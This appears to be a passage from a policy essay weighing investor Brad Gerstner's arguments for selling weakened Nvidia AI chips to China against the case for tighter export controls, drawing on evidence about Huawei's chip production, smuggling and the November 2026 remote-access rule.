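Gerstner's main argument for the trade was that it would keep Chinese developers on CUDA. He said half of the world's AI researchers and developers were in China, and that without Nvidia's chips they would write software for Huawei's and improve Huawei's tools, which would help Huawei sell to other countries. This is the strongest part of his case, because software habits can outlast any one chip. But the more Nvidia weakens a chip for security reasons, the less likely developers are to choose it. Chinese companies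 showed little interest in Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest ones to stop testing and ordering it.

Gerstner also pointed to the money the sales would bring in. In June, he talked about $40 billion of chip sales to China, up from the $15 billion he had cited in April, and did not explain the change. At the reported price, Nvidia would have had to sell 5 to 6 million B30s to reach $40 billion, at least three times the number of H20s that $15 billion represented. If profits grew in proportion to sales, the 21% tax on them would be $4.5 to $5 billion.

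Gerstner said Nvidia could put its profits from China into staying ahead. But Nvidia had earned $72.9 billion in its previous financial year and spent almost $34 billion buying back shares, so it was not short of money for research. His claim that losing $40 billion of sales would add $40 billion to the US trade deficit is also doubtful. TSMC made these chips in Taiwan, and a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China does not count as an American export in the customs figures.

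The trade would also have given the United States time to build its own supply of rare earths, which Gerstner expected to take years. Without a deal, he warned, there would be six quarters of disruption. He acknowledged that China would use the same years to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, and said he didn't mean the arrangement to be permanent. Whether America gains depends on which country makes better use of the delay. American efforts were at an early stage. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, a mining company whose large new magnet factory was due to open in 2028.

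Gerstner said his biggest concern was Taiwan. American leaders were telling the world that AI was essential to a country's survival, while telling China it couldn't have the chips. He thought China might then feel forced to seize Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best ones. Gurley agreed. A country that can't buy Taiwan's chips has less to lose if a war destroys the factories. But China has wanted control of Taiwan since long before AI mattered, and captured factories would soon need parts and servicing from Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. Gerstner also said the B30 would not "materially" advance China's AI, and if so, it's hard to see why getting it would change China's mind about a war.

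### What he has said since June 2025

A trade close to Gerstner's happened in July 2025, but with the H20. Lutnick told CNBC that the chip's return to China was part of an agreement over magnets. He also made nearly the same argument about developers as Gerstner. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* quotes him as saying, "We want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack." The agreement did not secure the supply of rare earths for long. In October, China announced much wider export controls on them, but after Trump and Xi met, it suspended those controls for a year.

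No direct comment by Gerstner on the July decision has surfaced. The reversal fitted his view that the H20 ban was a mistake, although in June he had presented the B30 as an answer to concerns about the H20's memory. CFA UK's *Brad Gerstner (Altimeter) talks to Jensen Huang (founder & CEO of NVIDIA)* (2025) lists Chinese AI chips and Nvidia's role in China among the topics of his interview with Huang that September, but the list doesn't show what he thought about them.

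There is no known statement from him on the H200 either. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, described Trump's decision as an attempt at a middle ground. Gerstner's remarks from earlier in 2025 support arguments both for and against the sale. The H200 was older than the Blackwell chips he wanted to withhold, and selling it might keep more developers on CUDA. But he had defended the B30 partly because it was bad for training, which the H200 does well.

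Gerstner's only known comment on the November 2026 rule is his remark on CNBC that new export rules were a headwind for chip companies. That is a judgement about share prices, and an investor could say the same about a rule he thought was necessary. His public remarks therefore don't show whether his position has changed since June 2025.

In the same interview, he weakened his earlier case by suggesting that competitors might overcome Nvidia's CUDA advantage. AMD would likely benefit, according to 24/7 Wall St. If developers can now easily move their work from CUDA to AMD's chips, Chinese developers may be able to move theirs to Huawei's, whether or not they buy from Nvidia in the meantime.

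## The case for tighter controls, and the evidence on each dispute

### Why supporters would restrict sales

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says leadership in AI depends on algorithms, data, hardware and energy. He rates the United States and China about equal on algorithms and data. China is ahead on energy, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while American output stayed flat, so chips are the remaining possible American advantage. *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) quotes Hammond and argues that H20s would let China serve more users and run more AI agents at once, even if they never helped it train a better model.

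AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives three reasons to doubt that Chinese engineers can make up for scarce chips with better methods. The two countries constantly copy each other's methods, so neither can get far ahead. If there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead. And researchers need chips to develop new methods. Sales to China also compete with sales to Americans, because chip production now limits how fast anyone can expand AI computing, according to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026). This argument applies better to the H200 than to the H20s Nvidia had already built by April 2025, which few Americans wanted.

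Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, is most worried about the Chinese military. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200 in December 2025, he said Chinese agencies can't do classified work on a public cloud in Malaysia but can take over chips inside China. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a military-linked institution that Washington has blacklisted since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026. The university was not supposed to get any, though two chips can't do much.

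These advocates were responding to Nvidia and the White House, and only indirectly to Gerstner. Hausenloy wrote when the administration had reportedly paused its plans to restrict the H20, eight days before Gerstner first defended sales of the chip on BG2. Alperovitch was attacking Huang's arguments. Lennart Heim of RAND and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, appeared on an earlier ChinaTalk episode, *EMERGENCY POD*, in August 2025 and responded to President Trump, who had called the H20 obsolete.

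That discussion also covered the fear, which Gerstner shares, that cutting off chips makes war over Taiwan more likely. Heim accepted the point only "on the margin". Miller noted that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and PCs, and that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still used much of its best production for phones. If China's government thought AI chips were worth a war, it would probably have given them priority over phone chips.

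### Do sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

Gerstner's main reason for selling weakened chips was to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis of the decision to allow H20 sales, agrees that Chinese companies would buy the chip, because CUDA was much easier to use than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. But Rhodium expected them to keep supporting Huawei, because Washington had cut them off before and could do so again. And if the US allowed better Nvidia chips into China whenever Huawei improved, helping Huawei would also help them get better Nvidia chips.

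Huawei has managed a similar change before. It kept its phone operating system, HarmonyOS, compatible with Android apps while developers rewrote their apps for it, then launched a version without Android in 2024. Rhodium reports that Huawei was working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips.

The Chinese government also influences what companies buy. Mueller points out in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024, almost a year before Washington stopped H20 sales. Energy-efficiency rules from the same year technically barred new H20 installations, though officials may not have enforced them. In 2025, regulators began telling companies directly to avoid Nvidia's chips. Mueller opposes the controls and thinks they are creating the rival that America fears. Rhodium also thinks the October 2022 controls greatly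 accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Both support Gerstner's view of how the problem arose, but that doesn't mean more sales would now reverse it.

Alperovitch thinks developers were never locked in to Nvidia. He pointed out that Anthropic and Google had reportedly trained leading models on Amazon's and Google's own chips, and said AI could do most of the work of rewriting software for a new chip. He probably overstates how easily Chinese companies can switch. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. But if Alperovitch is right, Gerstner has less reason to hope that sales will keep Chinese customers on Nvidia, and also less reason to fear losing them to Huawei, since they could easily switch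 back.

Miller asked whether the United States could ever use the dependence it hoped to create. To get concessions from China, Washington would have to threaten to stop the sales, and that threat is why Chinese companies keep a second supplier.

These arguments for tighter controls don't rule out selling chips to countries other than China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, supports exporting American computing power, "just not to China". But customers in those countries can buy one part of the American AI stack without committing to the rest. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American hardware abroad helps Chinese models spread.

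Gerstner would have strong evidence if a Chinese company that could buy all the H200s it wanted then cut its Huawei orders and stopped adapting its software to Huawei's chips. ByteDance and Tencent came closest to having that access, but Beijing wanted their H200s kept off the mainland, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping. For now Beijing's policy seems to matter more than developers' habits, so this argument is weaker than it was in April 2025.

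### How much the chips add

In April 2025 Gerstner said Huawei's chips were already better than the H20. He was right about raw computing speed. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about 76% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 by Huawei's own figures, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60%. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed, so the 910C was four or five times as fast as the H20.

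Nvidia's H20 could read memory faster than Huawei's 910C, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.2, according to Heim. With the 70-gigabyte model from earlier, a single user would get at most 57 tokens a second on the H20 and 46 on the 910C.

Huawei also sells a system, the CloudMatrix 384, that links 384 Ascend chips to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. If each Ascend is worth 0.76 of an H100 and each Blackwell 2.5, Huawei's system does about 60% more arithmetic than Nvidia's but needs more than five times as many chips. On those figures, Huawei needs 3.3 Ascends to match one Blackwell, a little more than the two or three Gerstner estimated.

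His comparison leaves out how many chips Huawei could make, which Heim considered far more important than their quality. US officials put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, and Heim noted that Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times as many. The official figure now looks too low, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

On that higher estimate, the value of a million H20s depends on what China uses them for. Even if every Ascend made in 2025 had been a 910C, the H20s would have added more than one and a half times as much memory speed as Huawei's whole output, though only a quarter as much arithmetic. So someone worried about China training models can call the sale minor, as Gerstner did, but there is reason to think it enormous if the worry is China using AI across its economy and army.

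Much of Huawei's 2025 chip output relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. Rhodium reports that Huawei had obtained the TSMC parts through two little-known Chinese companies. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck in Ascend production in September 2025.

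Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

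Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of one of Huawei's largest sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

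At the price assumed earlier, Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October 2026 came to roughly 80,000 chips. If they were all H200s, China bought about as much computing power in those three months as Huawei had running at Horinger.

Gerstner has a better case for Huawei's latest chips. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, matches the H20's memory speed and is much faster at arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that, at an assumed price of $20,000, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so other Chinese companies would still be short.

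Money limits Chinese companies too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that China puts more effort into efficient models and wide adoption than into the largest models. So scarce chips are probably China's biggest handicap at the frontier but matter less elsewhere.

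The most useful new evidence would be teardowns of Huawei's 950DT chips and a reliable count of how many use Chinese memory. If Huawei can make a million a year without foreign parts, importing H20s or even H200s would give China little that it could not soon supply itself. If Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand, advocates of tighter controls are right that each licensed chip fills a gap in China's supply.

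### Can Washington enforce the controls?

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that is about 750,000 chips.

Some of their evidence comes from customs records. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The gap alone proves little, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate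 the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed H200s may account for some of it, though Nvidia's reported sales of them were much smaller.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) relies more on indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it estimates the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. These estimates are rough, but together they make it hard to dismiss smuggling as Sacks did in 2025.

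Chinese companies could rent chips instead of smuggling them. Heim said in August 2025 that ByteDance was building many clusters in Malaysia, where it could use whatever chips it wanted. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote use of 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year.

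The November 2026 rule was meant to close this route. BIS (2026) says it brings the limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule treats computing power for Chinese companies as "significant" above a score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across all the sites an operator has linked together. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips takes on Chinese customers. Data centres that served such customers above the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

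Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. They also point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Mueller argues that the leaks show controls can't work unless the government extends them to more and more of the digital economy. The November rule, which limits whom a Malaysian data centre may serve, gives his argument some support. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames officials who took months to act on warnings, but says the controls still slowed China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says controls can only slow China,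 and that preventing large-scale smuggling will be exceedingly difficult.

The distribution of computing power supports the second view. Epoch AI's customs data, which Croucher cites, suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. China could probably have bought much more in an open market, although American companies' larger budgets explain part of the difference. The controls seem to have held China back even though they have been leaky.

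Several bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would write controls on rented chips into law, making them harder for a later administration to drop. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to check that chips stay where the licence says they should. The GAIN Act, which Alperovitch said Huang had killed, would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has backed tighter limits on hardware exports. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

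The months after the February deadline will test both sides' arguments. If smuggled Nvidia servers become scarcer and much more expensive in China, and Chinese companies lose rented capacity, then weak enforcement was the problem. If prices barely move because the trade has shifted to other countries, Mueller will have the better argument.

### Whose interests are speaking

Several writers want both slower AI and tight controls on China, and they explain publicly how the two goals fit together. Their arguments weigh against Gerstner's charge, which he took from Sacks, that such people were only posing as China hawks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) calls for serious efforts to ensure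 that China holds back too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, complains that Nvidia's sales to China have pushed American AI companies to go faster.

Other supporters of controls want American AI to speed up. Alperovitch said he was not an "AI doomer" and urged companies to make their engineers use AI. Croucher wants the United States to build faster while guarding its chips. Export controls would be an odd choice for someone who only wanted to slow AI down, since many of the chips China can't buy go to American companies in a shortage.

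The critics have firmer grounds for suspecting Nvidia, because it earns money from the sales it lobbies for. Alperovitch thinks Nvidia needs China all the more because its largest American customers are designing their own chips. In 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce official in charge of export controls about an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Croucher. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China. Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated as chief executive on 23 November, told Congress on 1 December that the company had broken no trade laws, Pensalwar reports.

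But companies on the other side have money at stake too. Mueller accuses the leading AI developers of seeking protection from Chinese competitors. The GAIN Act would have put Microsoft and Amazon, which supported it, ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips.

Without evidence such as private emails or funding records, the charge that particular campaigners were hiding their real reasons is guesswork. It's easier to check whether people's arguments change when their interests do. Gerstner says he has cut his Nvidia holding and ordered more shares in Anthropic, which may benefit from tighter controls. If he still argues for selling chips to China, it will be harder to attribute his view to his portfolio.
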